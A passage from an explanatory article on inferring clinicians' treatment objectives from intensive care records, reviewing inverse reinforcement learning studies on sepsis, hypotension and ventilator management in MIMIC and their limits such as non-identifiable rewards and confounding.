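# Inferring treatment objectives from clinicians' recorded decisions

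## What does it mean to infer a treatment objective from medical records?

Inferring a treatment objective means using the treatments clinicians gave to work out what they were trying to achieve or avoid. Take a patient in intensive care who has sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs, and whose blood pressure has dropped. The clinician can give fluid into a vein, start a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), do both, or do neither and monitor the patient. The choice goes into the electronic health record ("the record"), the hospital's store of measurements, orders, treatments and notes. The reason may go into a note or may not be recorded. For more than a decade, machine learning researchers have tried to infer such reasons from thousands of recorded choices, mostly in sepsis and other intensive care. Others have searched the same records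 for better treatments than the ones clinicians chose.

### Fluids or vasopressors

The international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis* explains that blood pressure falls because the vessels widen, the heart pumps less strongly and fluid leaks out of the circulation. Intravenous fluid refills the vessels, but too much can end up in the lungs. A vasopressor narrows the vessels without adding volume, but it can deprive an organ of blood.

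How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, remains in dispute. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (low-certainty evidence), followed by a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low (very low certainty). For patients who have had that much fluid and still have poor circulation, they suggest either a liberal or a restrictive approach, depending on the patient and the hospital. They are firmer about the target, a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg (moderate certainty).

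Trials have not settled how much fluid to give in septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either restricted fluid and an early vasopressor or more fluid and a later vasopressor. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, though fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* compares this result with two earlier trials. In CLOVERS, 14.0% of patients on restricted fluids and 14.9% on liberal fluids died before going home. In CLASSIC, 90-day mortality was 42.3% with restricted fluids and 42.1% with standard care.

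Peter Jones, who led the New Zealand arm of ARISE FLUIDS, concluded in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient. The review is more cautious, noting that a trial designed to detect a difference does not establish that two strategies are equivalent when it finds none. The confidence interval in ARISE FLUIDS included a difference of 2.7 days in either direction.

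Clinicians have latitude, which is partly why their choices are interesting. A preference for early vasopressors might reflect a wish to keep fluid out of the lungs, or it might equally reflect which beds were free. Peake and colleagues point out that hospitals typically give vasopressors in intensive care, and that a strategy relying on them can increase demand for beds.

### What MIMIC holds

Most of the studies use MIMIC, a public family of de-identified intensive care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Most of the sepsis work uses MIMIC-III, which covers more than forty thousand patients between 2001 and 2012. It includes vital signs recorded about once an hour, laboratory results, drugs, fluid balances, caregivers' notes, imaging reports and dates of death, including deaths after discharge (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*).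 Its successor, MIMIC-IV, runs to 2022 and holds 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*).

MIMIC-IV is larger than its predecessor but has less free text. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) explains that the notes consist of discharge summaries and radiology reports, and that de-identification removed the section on the patient's social history. A researcher therefore cannot look up the daily progress note in which a clinician might have explained a change of plan. The caregiver field in the intensive care tables identifies the person who documented an event, who may not be the person who carried it out.

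Information can also be in the database but never reach the algorithm. MIMIC-III records code status, which covers whether staff should attempt resuscitation, but the algorithm receives it only if a researcher decides to include it. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) gives a typical input for sepsis, with 48 indicators for each four-hour window, grouped under demographics and static scores, laboratory values, vital signs, and fluid intake and output. These include the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness, so the input distinguishes a drowsy patient from an alert one. But the guideline panel wants clinicians to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, from signs that include mottled skin and an ashen appearance. None of the four headings covers these signs or the family's wishes.

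### From a hospital stay to states, actions and rewards

Researchers describe a patient's stay as data in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual version for sepsis, with 19,275 MIMIC-III patients and 47 features for every four-hour step. The state, s, is the summary of the patient that the algorithm receives at one point in time. The action, a, is the treatment for that step. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the treatment, or the probability of each treatment, in each state. Researchers estimate the clinicians' policy from what clinicians did. The set-up has hardly changed since 2018. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) still describes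 a window from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, or at most 18 steps.

The actions are the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Gottesman and colleagues defined the levels as zero plus the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used fixed boundaries, which for a four-hour step are as follows.

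| Level | Fluid over four hours (ml) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

A patient who gets 750 ml of fluid and a vasopressor that peaks at 0.1 falls in level 2 for both. The grid records how much of each was given but not which came first. In ARISE FLUIDS, the median vasopressor start was 0.4 hours after randomisation in one group and 1.4 hours in the other, and a four-hour step can hide that one-hour difference. Of the thirteen sepsis studies that Sun and Tang tabulated, ten used only four-hour steps, a choice they trace to the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis policy from 2018. When they compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, the one-hour and two-hour policies did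 best overall under one of their two learning methods.

A reward function, r, is a numerical score for states and treatments that stands for the objective. Gottesman and colleagues gave no reward until the last step, then a positive one if the patient survived and a negative one otherwise. The value of a policy is the total reward that patients would collect under it on average:

V^π = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

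The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If survival earns +100 and death −100, γ is 0.95, patients average 13 steps, and 21% of them die, the clinicians' policy has a value of roughly 0.95^13 × (79 − 21), or 30. The action value Q(s, a) is the average total discounted reward for patients who start in state s, receive treatment a, and are then treated according to the policy.

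### Copying, inferring and optimising

Researchers do three quite different things with data in this form, and it is easy to take one for another.

Imitation learning only predicts what clinicians would do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) estimates the probability of each treatment in each state under current practice. Sun and Tang used nearest neighbours, finding the recorded states most like a given one and counting how often clinicians gave each treatment. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) applies the idea to children on a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body. The researchers had to infer even the clinicians' actions, and took a rise in arterial oxygen from 50 to 100 mm Hg, for instance, as a sign that a clinician had intervened. Researchers can make such predictions without believing that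 clinicians choose well, but they need that belief to offer the predictions to other clinicians as advice.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function under which the recorded decisions would be good ones. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) asks, "What are clinicians optimizing for with these vasopressor interventions?", partly because clinicians' true goals may differ from their stated ones. This approach makes a strong assumption about clinicians' decisions. Chadi and Mousannif, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, call the clinicians' policy "presumably optimal", and Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume it is near-optimal. Weaker assumptions are possible. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives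 for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes learning from comparisons between patients' courses, which can work with imperfect care. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, object that treating the records as demonstrations of optimal care undercuts the hope of improving on that care.

In offline reinforcement learning, the analyst chooses a reward, then uses stored data to search for the policy that maximises it, without trying treatments on patients. In sepsis, the reward is commonly +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if not. The method requires that clinicians treated similar patients differently often enough to allow a comparison, and that the state includes whatever influenced both their choices and the patients' outcomes. It doesn't require assumptions about what clinicians wanted or whether they chose well.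 Because the analyst chose the reward, the resulting policy is not evidence of clinicians' aims.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) offers indirect evidence about clinicians' aims. It compares a reward for survival with a reward for correcting the immediate disturbance of the circulation, and the short-term reward produced policies closer to what clinicians did. That fits a bedside goal of restoring blood pressure, which is also the guideline target. But a clinician who wants the patient to live, and who believes that restoring blood pressure is the way to achieve it, would make the same decisions. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians care about blood pressure more than survival.

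In practice the tasks overlap. Benac and colleagues note that researchers often infer a reward only as a step towards imitation. Sun and Tang's procedure first trains a model to imitate the clinicians, then optimises survival among the treatments to which that model assigns a high enough probability.

### The noisy-choice model

Clinicians faced with the same recorded state do not always do the same thing. An analyst who insisted that every decision be the best one under the inferred reward would be stuck at the first disagreement, or would fall back on a reward of zero for everything, under which all treatments tie and any behaviour is optimal. Inverse methods commonly use a noisy-choice model instead:

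P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The probability that a clinician chooses a treatment is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), so better treatments are more likely, but clinicians still sometimes choose worse ones. β sets how strongly choices depend on Q. At β = 0, each of the 25 treatments has a probability of 4%. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the best one. If one treatment's Q exceeds another's by 1, clinicians would choose it 2.7 times as often with β = 1 and about 148 times as often with β = 5. Benac and colleagues fix the temperature, which is 1/β, at 0.3, which makes the ratio about 28.

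To fit the model, the analyst proposes a reward function, estimates Q for it, computes how probable the recorded treatments would be, and adjusts the reward to make them more probable. In the Bayesian version that Riachi and colleagues describe, Q is calculated as if the best treatment were chosen at every later step of the stay, whereas the maximum-entropy version of Benac and colleagues treats later choices as noisy too. Both versions require a new estimate of Q each time the reward changes. Riachi and colleagues warn that these estimates are inaccurate for treatments that clinicians rarely used, and the error then carries over into the inferred reward.

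β also has to absorb a great deal. Slips, differences in training and plain disagreement all lower it, and so do good reasons for a choice that happen to be absent from the data.

### Why many rewards fit the same decisions

Even complete records of infinitely many patients would not identify a unique reward function. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step, with N steps left in the stay, raises Q(s, a) by c(1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) for every treatment. The resulting extra factor cancels from the top and bottom of the formula for the choice probabilities, so c cannot be inferred from the choices. This holds only if N is the same for every treatment. If a treatment changes when the patient dies or leaves, a positive c rewards longer stays. The scale of the rewards cannot be inferred either, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

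A less obvious case, which matters more in medicine, follows from a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that Riachi and colleagues cite. The result adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole stay, the additions cancel in pairs. If Φ is zero once the stay has ended, only −Φ(s) for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every treatment. Suppose the original reward credits only survival, and Φ is high when the organs are working well. The altered reward also credits each improvement in organ function during the stay, then subtracts the last value of Φ at the end. Both rewards predict identical decisions in every state. Clinicians' choices alone therefore cannot show whether they value working organs for their own sake or only as a means to survival.

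Yu and colleagues, for example, inferred a reward for managing mechanical ventilation, and Riachi and colleagues examine their work. The reward had seven weights, covering stable vital signs, hours on the ventilator and success in taking patients off it. The policy based on the inferred weights matched clinicians' sedative doses 54.2% of the time. A policy based on seven equal weights matched them 53.5% of the time, although the two sets of weights were very different. Both policies matched decisions about ventilation itself more than 99% of the time, but this means little because there are only two options and one is rare. Policies based on randomly drawn weights did much worse, so the decisions did rule out some rewards. Riachi and colleagues suspect that the reward's components move together, because a failed attempt to remove the breathing tube upsets the vital signs and adds hours on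 the ventilator. Analysts can narrow the range of possible rewards by building the reward from a few clinical features and by reporting a probability distribution over the weights, but then part of the answer comes from the analyst.

### Private information and confounding by indication

Private information is anything the clinician knew and used that is absent from the data the algorithm receives. Benac and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary medical uncertainty, where part of the patient's condition is hidden from both clinician and researcher. Ashen skin, a request from the family and a shortage of beds can all be private information. So can a code status that is in the database but was left out of the state by the researcher. When such information is missing, a sound decision can look like an error, or the algorithm can infer an objective the clinician never had.

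Private information is a hidden confounder when it affects both the treatment and the outcome. A physician's habit of trying one drug first affects the treatment but need not affect the outcome in any other way. Severity affects both, since sicker patients get more treatment and die more often. Epidemiologists call this pattern confounding by indication, and it can make a useful drug look lethal. The invented figures below illustrate this for a vasopressor that lowers the death rate in every patient group.

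| | With vasopressor | Without vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 16 of 200 die (8%) | 80 of 800 die (10%) |
| More ill | 320 of 800 die (40%) | 100 of 200 die (50%) |
| All patients | 336 of 1,000 die (34%) | 180 of 1,000 die (18%) |

An analyst whose state includes severity can compare patients within each row and will find the benefit. If severity was apparent only from how the patient looked, the analyst has just the bottom row, where treated patients die almost twice as often. A switch to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering after a decision not to prolong life, biases the comparison the other way. Clinicians stop the vasopressor and the patient dies, so going without the drug looks more dangerous than it is. The usual sepsis cohort excludes palliative patients, but only those identified in the record.

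Confounding affects the three tasks differently. Predicting what clinicians do does not use outcomes, so a model that copies them avoids this error. A policy optimised for survival is directly exposed to it. Inverse reinforcement learning is also exposed, though less visibly, because calculating Q requires an estimate of how each treatment affects the patient. More data of the same kind will not help, and Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check can establish that the data include every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the data include the important factors and whether the state representation keeps them. For a patient on vasopressors, that could mean deciding whether the last dose is enough or whether the algorithm needs the total since admission.

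## How have researchers extracted clinicians' reward functions, and what did they find?

Few researchers have tried to recover a reward function from intensive care records. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2022 review, covers six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, and only two of them used inverse reinforcement learning. The easiest attempt to follow is Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020), which is about treating hypotension, or low blood pressure.

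Researchers started from the observation that clinicians don't state all of their goals. An intensivist who gives a vasopressor may say the goal is to raise the patient's blood pressure. But the intensivist is also trying to keep the dose low, because too much of the drug is dangerous, and takes for granted that raising blood pressure is useful only if the patient survives. An algorithm given only the stated goal could pursue it in ways no clinician would accept. If researchers could infer the unstated goals from thousands of decisions, clinicians could inspect them, and designers could build them into advisory software.

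### Telling real decisions from simulated ones

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III who were over 15 and had between 6 and 360 hours of data. They divided each stay into 30-minute steps instead of the usual four-hour ones, and sorted treatments into the usual grid of 25 combinations. The state consisted of 11 fixed characteristics such as age and severity at admission, 18 vital signs and laboratory values, and 18 flags showing whether each value was a new measurement. They set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

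Most inverse methods come from robotics and automated driving, where researchers can test a candidate policy and observe the results. They can't do that with patients, so Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez adapted one of these methods, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, to work from stored ("batch") data alone. The method sets a policy against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's treatment decisions from the recorded ones.

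1. Train an imitation policy to predict the clinicians' treatment from the state, and use it as the starting policy.
2. Simulate patients under the current policy. When a simulated patient in state s receives treatment a, find the k most similar recorded states in which clinicians gave a, and take the next state, s′, from one of those.
3. Train the discriminator, D, to tell recorded steps (s, a, s′) from simulated ones.
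4. Turn its output into a reward, R = log D − log(1 − D).
5. Re-optimise the policy for that reward.
6. Return to step 2, and repeat until the simulated steps look like the recorded ones.

D is high when a step looks real. If D is a probability, a step that the discriminator rates 90% likely to be real earns log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A step rated at 50% earns nothing, and one rated at 10% earns −2.2. The policy collects more reward by treating patients as clinicians did. Because later rewards count too, it also gains by steering patients into the states that clinicians steered them into. (In practice the researchers trained D to widen the gap between its average score for recorded steps and its average for simulated ones, since they had seen signs that the usual training objective was unstable.)

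Step 1 uses an imitation policy because the simulation is only reliable close to the data. A policy that started at random would soon give patients treatments that no similar patient had received. Even with the imitation policy, the lookup sometimes found too few neighbours, so the researchers widened the search or used data from patients who had received the most similar treatment.

Simulated patients respond as recorded patients did, so any confounding in the records carries over into the simulation. The algorithm may then have to find a reward function that fits clinicians' repeated choice of a treatment that appears harmful.

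### Forcing the reward into readable ranges

A reward that comes out of a neural network with dozens of inputs is no use to a clinician who wants to inspect it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning allows the researcher to split it in two:

R(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The terms in Φ are the shaping terms from Ng's result, which leave the best decisions unchanged. The remaining term, g(s), scores the patient's condition, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez propose it as the clinicians' goal. Many versions of g would fit the same decisions, so the researchers chose a form that clinicians could read.

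Intensivists told the researchers in interviews that they think about sickness in discrete terms, for example judging a blood pressure acceptable or worrying. The researchers therefore built g as a deep neural decision tree, a network that sorts each measurement into ranges and attaches one reward to each combination of ranges. With clinicians' advice, they chose mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen). They set three ranges for each of the five measurements, giving 3^5, or 243, combinations, and the algorithm learned the boundaries between ranges. To keep the result short, they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of the 243 weights towards zero.

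This form limits which goals the method can find. The function g has no input for dose, so it cannot represent a preference for keeping the vasopressor low, which was the researchers' own example of a goal that clinicians leave unsaid. It also has no term for survival, so a clinician who cared only about survival would appear to care about blood pressure, urine and the other three inputs.

*Extracting Clinician's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2022) explains each action by the outcomes that might follow it and uses another readable form, generalised additive models. In their basic form, these models give every measurement its own curve and add the curves together, so a clinician can check the curves one by one. A plain sum cannot represent low blood pressure as worse when urine output is also low, though a table of combinations can.

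### What the hypotension reward looked like

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez judged their policies by action matching, the share of held-out decisions in which the policy's preferred treatment was the one the clinician gave. Plain imitation matched 73.7%, the policy for the flexible reward, with no restriction on g, matched 71.1%, and the policy for the readable reward matched 64.4%. Accuracy therefore fell as the methods offered more explanation. When the policy for the readable reward was wrong, it was usually off by one level of fluid or one level of vasopressor. It did worst at high doses, where the researchers suspect that clinicians were responding to factors beyond the five measurements. The patients given these doses are the sickest, and knowing what the clinicians were trying to do would be most useful for them.

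The researchers fitted an ordinary decision tree with 243 end points to the flexible reward, and its typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to no fit at all. The readable reward is therefore quite different from the flexible one, not a summary of it, yet both produced policies that agreed with clinicians on roughly two decisions in three.

About 73 of the 243 combinations had a non-trivial weight. The lowest reward went to patients with low blood pressure, low urine output, a high heart rate, and middling lactate and creatinine. High rewards went to patients with normal or high blood pressure, good urine output, and a steady heart rate and lactate. Creatinine showed no strong signal, which the researchers attributed to fluids and vasopressors not controlling it directly.

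The researchers showed this reward to one practising intensivist. He accepted the upper boundary for blood pressure, and the cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The lower boundary for blood pressure, about 47 mm Hg, was below what he expected, but it made sense to him as a level to avoid, since one might act at 55 to keep from reaching 47. The boundaries for heart rate, lactate and creatinine differed from his. He suggested that the signal was weaker there because the two treatments mainly target blood pressure and urine output. He confirmed that the goal was to raise both, and the researchers report that he came away more confident about choosing a reward for later work.

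He rejected parts of the reward in the middle of the scale. In places it penalised bad creatinine more than bad blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez respond that some oddities were to be expected because their policy matched clinicians imperfectly. That is fair, but the parts he accepted came from the same imperfect match.

The favourable trends for heart rate and lactate are also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that clinicians may be protecting these measurements without aiming at them. But several measurements tend to improve together when a patient's circulation recovers, so an algorithm can spread the reward among them whether or not clinicians were considering lactate.

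Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that clinicians make several decisions on grounds that are not in the data, that the state uses only the latest observations, and that the "clinician policy" mixes many people's decisions. Other readable rewards might fit equally well. The combinations at the two extremes stayed much the same across repeated runs, but the order of those in the middle changed. They offer the result as a starting point for clinicians who want to define a reward, and it is good enough for that purpose.

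### Ventilators and sedatives

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) asked what clinicians weigh when they take patients off a ventilator and set the dose of propofol, a common sedative. Riachi and colleagues used this study to show that very different rewards can lead to similar decisions, and its details strengthen their point.

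Yu and colleagues started with 8,860 ventilated adults in MIMIC-III. They dropped patients who spent less than a day on the ventilator or died in hospital, and ended with 707 admissions in which clinicians used propofol. Excluding deaths removed patients who came off the ventilator as part of comfort care, so the reward describes clinicians' aims only for patients who survived their hospital stay.

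Yu and colleagues first tried apprenticeship learning, which in its original form adjusts the weights of a reward until the resulting policy produces the same averages as the experts, such as the same average hours on the ventilator. The method never settled on an answer. They attributed this to features that depend on the length of the stay and the number of times a patient went on and off the ventilator. Both depend on the patient's personal situation, the shortage of intensive care beds and the doctor's preferences, so these features do not reliably separate expert policies from non-expert ones. The researchers then switched to the Bayesian method, which does not rely on such averages.

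Yu and colleagues chose seven components for the reward function, based on one hospital's conditions for removing a breathing tube, and used the algorithm to infer only their weights, which add up to 1. Time spent on the ventilator (0.28) and vital signs within a safe range (0.26) together received more than half the total weight, while sudden changes in vital signs received 0.06. Yu and colleagues describe the largest weight as a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds it to the reward, which would make every extra hour a benefit.

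Yu and colleagues tested how much the weights mattered by comparing the inferred reward with one that had seven equal weights and three that had random weights.

| Weights in the reward | Ventilation decisions matched | Sedation decisions matched | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, first set | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random, second set | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
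| Random, third set | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

The 99.7% match on ventilation belongs to the inferred reward; Riachi and colleagues swap the two ventilation figures. The 53.5% they quote for sedation under equal weights is the match on ventilation and sedation together. On sedation alone, inferred and equal weights differ by only 0.3 points, and a randomly drawn set of weights did as well as either.

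The high match rates for ventilation don't show whether the policy ever picks the right moment to remove the tube, which is the decision Yu and colleagues set out to explain. They recorded whether the patient was on or off the ventilator every ten minutes, which gave about 150,100 steps for 141 test admissions, or some 1,060 each. The state included the patient's current ventilator status, so a policy that left every patient as they were could miss three changes per admission and still match the clinicians 99.7% of the time. Riachi and colleagues ask for precision and recall instead, which would show what share of the policy's removals were real ones and what share of the real ones it found.

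Yu and colleagues conclude that clinicians give more attention to physiological stability than to oxygen levels and ventilator settings. Part of their evidence is that age, heart rate and breathing rate had the most influence on the policy they learned. But the same three variables also had the most influence on the policy with equal weights, which contains no information about what clinicians want. The pattern probably reflects the reward components the researchers specified and the way patients' conditions change.

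Yu and colleagues also split the test patients by how well the ventilator was managed. Patients in the "expert" group went on the ventilator once and passed the trial of breathing unaided. The policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in that group and 63.4% among patients who had gone back on the ventilator, who were classed as non-expert cases. They argue that experts' rewards are harder to recover. If so, the method works least well for the clinicians whose aims it was meant to capture.

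### Deep inverse methods for sepsis

*Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (Yu, Ren and Liu, 2019) used data to choose some of its candidate goals, whereas people chose them in the ventilation study. A small decision tree, the "mini-tree", first identifies the measurements that best predict death. An inverse method that uses deep neural networks then finds weights for them. The tree selected the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot.

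A fuller version in 2023 used data from 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, 14.5% of whom died. Its best reward combined changes in oxygen pressure, clotting time, blood pressure and lactate. The policy that maximised this reward had an estimated mortality about 3.2 percentage points below the clinicians' 14.6%. A reward with only oxygen pressure and clotting time gave 14.7%, no better than the clinicians. These estimates come from a curve that relates calculated values to past deaths, so they are weak evidence that the policy would save lives.

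A deeper problem with using the results as evidence of clinicians' aims is that they conflict with the method's own assumption. The method infers a reward by assuming that the clinicians' treatment was optimal for it, in which case no policy could do better by that reward. Yet the learned policies gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians, so by the inferred reward the clinicians were overtreating. It is hard to believe both that they were overtreating and that the reward describes what they wanted. The mini-tree adds to the problem because it selects measurements for their link with death, and a measurement can predict death very well without being something a clinician is trying to change.

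Prothrombin time may be a case of this. It appears again in *Logic-Logit* (2026), which uses MIMIC-IV to learn short rules for doctors' choice of drugs in sepsis. One rule links norepinephrine, a vasopressor, to a prothrombin time above 12.6 and a diastolic blood pressure of 59 or less. The paper describes its rules as consistent with medical knowledge, and this one may accurately describe who gets the drug. But clinicians give norepinephrine to treat low blood pressure. A long prothrombin time means slow clotting, which is common in very sick patients, so it could be in the rule only as a sign of how sick they are.

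### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly tries to relax the assumption that all clinicians pursue one fixed reward and do so well. In *Pruning the path to optimal care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2025) remove decisions that differ sharply from those of peers, then infer the reward again. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* derives its reward from discharge summaries instead of treatment decisions.

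Islam's (2026) dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, allows the reward to differ between patients and to change during a stay. One method, THEMES, divides each patient's stay into coherent periods. It groups periods with similar decisions, learns a policy for each group, and uses a reward inferred from the groups to adjust the boundaries between periods. This is closer to how intensive care works than a single reward from admission to discharge. A later method, HALIDE, also gives each decision a weight between 0 and 1 based on the quality of the example it came from. Islam uses this weight to determine how much to trust each decision and keeps it separate from the reward, which describes what the decisions were meant to achieve.

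Islam found that THEMES predicted clinicians' actions better than single-reward methods on three sets of septic shock records. This is evidence that clinicians' behaviour varies in patterned ways, but not that their aims vary, because a clinician with one unchanging aim would also act differently as the patient's condition changed in ways the record missed.

The strongest of the recent studies, by Benac and colleagues, addresses that possibility directly. They again studied hypotension, this time in MIMIC-IV, with hourly steps and four options: no treatment, a fluid bolus, a vasopressor, or both. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with all 14 clinical variables matched 63.2% of the clinicians' actions. They then kept the shared reward fixed and allowed a small adjustment to it for each patient, representing whatever the clinician knew that wasn't in the record. This raised the match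 to 89.4%.

Benac and colleagues also ran the method with every clinical variable hidden, leaving only elapsed time as input. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning still matched 54.8% of decisions, so the fourteen patient measurements had added less than nine percentage points. With personal adjustments, the time-only version matched 90.2%, slightly more than the version with all the variables. The adjustments were larger, as one would expect, and the researchers are mainly interested in their size as a gauge of missing information.

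The method fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own recorded treatments, so the 89.4% figure is not a forecast for new patients. Benac and colleagues note that an unrestricted adjustment could encode the whole treatment sequence and match it perfectly. They show that one shared reward plus modest hidden context can account for most of the decisions. They prefer this explanation to clinical error because they assume from the start that clinicians are close to optimal. Someone who trusted the records more than the clinicians could interpret the same 63.2% figure as evidence of mistakes.

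### What would validate an inferred reward?

Researchers have begun to build on inferred rewards. For example, *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a reward for sepsis care as a step towards explaining unequal treatment. If the reward is wrong, a difference in what was recorded about two groups of patients could be mistaken for a difference in what clinicians wanted for them.

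Researchers usually check a reward by action matching, which compares the best policy for that reward with what clinicians do. If the two look nothing alike, either the reward is a poor account of clinicians' aims or the model of how patients respond is wrong. All three of Yu and colleagues' random sets of weights clearly failed this test. A good match is much weaker evidence about a reward, because Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez got their best match from the imitation policy, which has no reward in it. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) similarly argues that standard metrics for learned policies assess imitation and cannot detect whether a policy follows clinical principles.

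Choosing better examples to imitate does not remove the difficulty. According to *Smart Imitator* (2025), early imitation methods copied all clinicians' actions, later ones copied only the actions that led to good outcomes, and both treated the copied actions as optimal. But patients can survive bad decisions and die after good ones, and even a policy that closely matched the selected decisions would be compatible with many reward functions.

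Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez repeated their analysis and found the same extremes of the hypotension reward on every run. This ruled out chance variation between training runs as the explanation, but not an error caused by missing information, because every run used the same records.

Researchers know the true reward in a simulator, unlike in hospital records, so they can check whether a method recovers it. Before turning to patients, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tested their method on two standard toy problems. In one, where a car must swing out of a valley, it recovered a simple reward very close to the true one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. Such tests can expose a faulty algorithm, but they reveal little about real clinicians unless the simulated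 ones share their complications, such as information that the algorithm never receives. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) adds the condition that clinicians' behaviour must encode a coherent reward. Toy problems meet this condition because the researcher specifies the reward that drives the behaviour.

The remaining evidence is expert approval, which has some value because an intensivist would reject a reward that favoured low blood pressure. But the intensivist in the hypotension study already knew what the answer ought to be. Clinicians had helped to choose the five measurements, and anyone trained in intensive care would expect good blood pressure and urine output to score well, so he would probably also have approved of a reward copied from a textbook.

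Suppose an expert approves 95% of correct rewards, and also 80% of rewards that are wrong but conventional. Someone who thinks a reward has an even chance of being correct should raise that estimate only to 54% if the expert approves (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.80), but lower it to 20% if the expert objects (0.05 divided by 0.05 + 0.20). An objection is far more informative than approval, so the complaint about creatinine deserved more weight than it got. The blood pressure boundary of 47 shows the opposite risk. It surprised the intensivist, but he thought of a reason for it, and possible evidence against the reward was then treated as evidence for it.

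Researchers could make the expert's opinion stronger evidence by asking for the expected ranges and priorities in writing before showing the result. They could also mix the inferred reward with plausible decoys, including one with equal weights, and see whether clinicians who treated these patients could pick out the inferred one.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez want to infer goals because goals should carry over to new situations better than rules do. For a harder test, researchers could take a reward inferred at one hospital, work out the best policy for it at another hospital with different patients or drugs, and check whether that policy predicts the second hospital's decisions better than one that copies the first hospital's habits. It should, if the clinicians in both places want the same things and the reward captures them. Neither Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez nor Yu and colleagues could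 run this comparison, because all their patients came from the same hospital in Boston.

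## What goes wrong when the clinician saw something the record omits?

Clinicians in all of these studies had information that the algorithm lacked. A small invented example, with one decision per patient, shows how this can lead to wrong inferences about their objectives.

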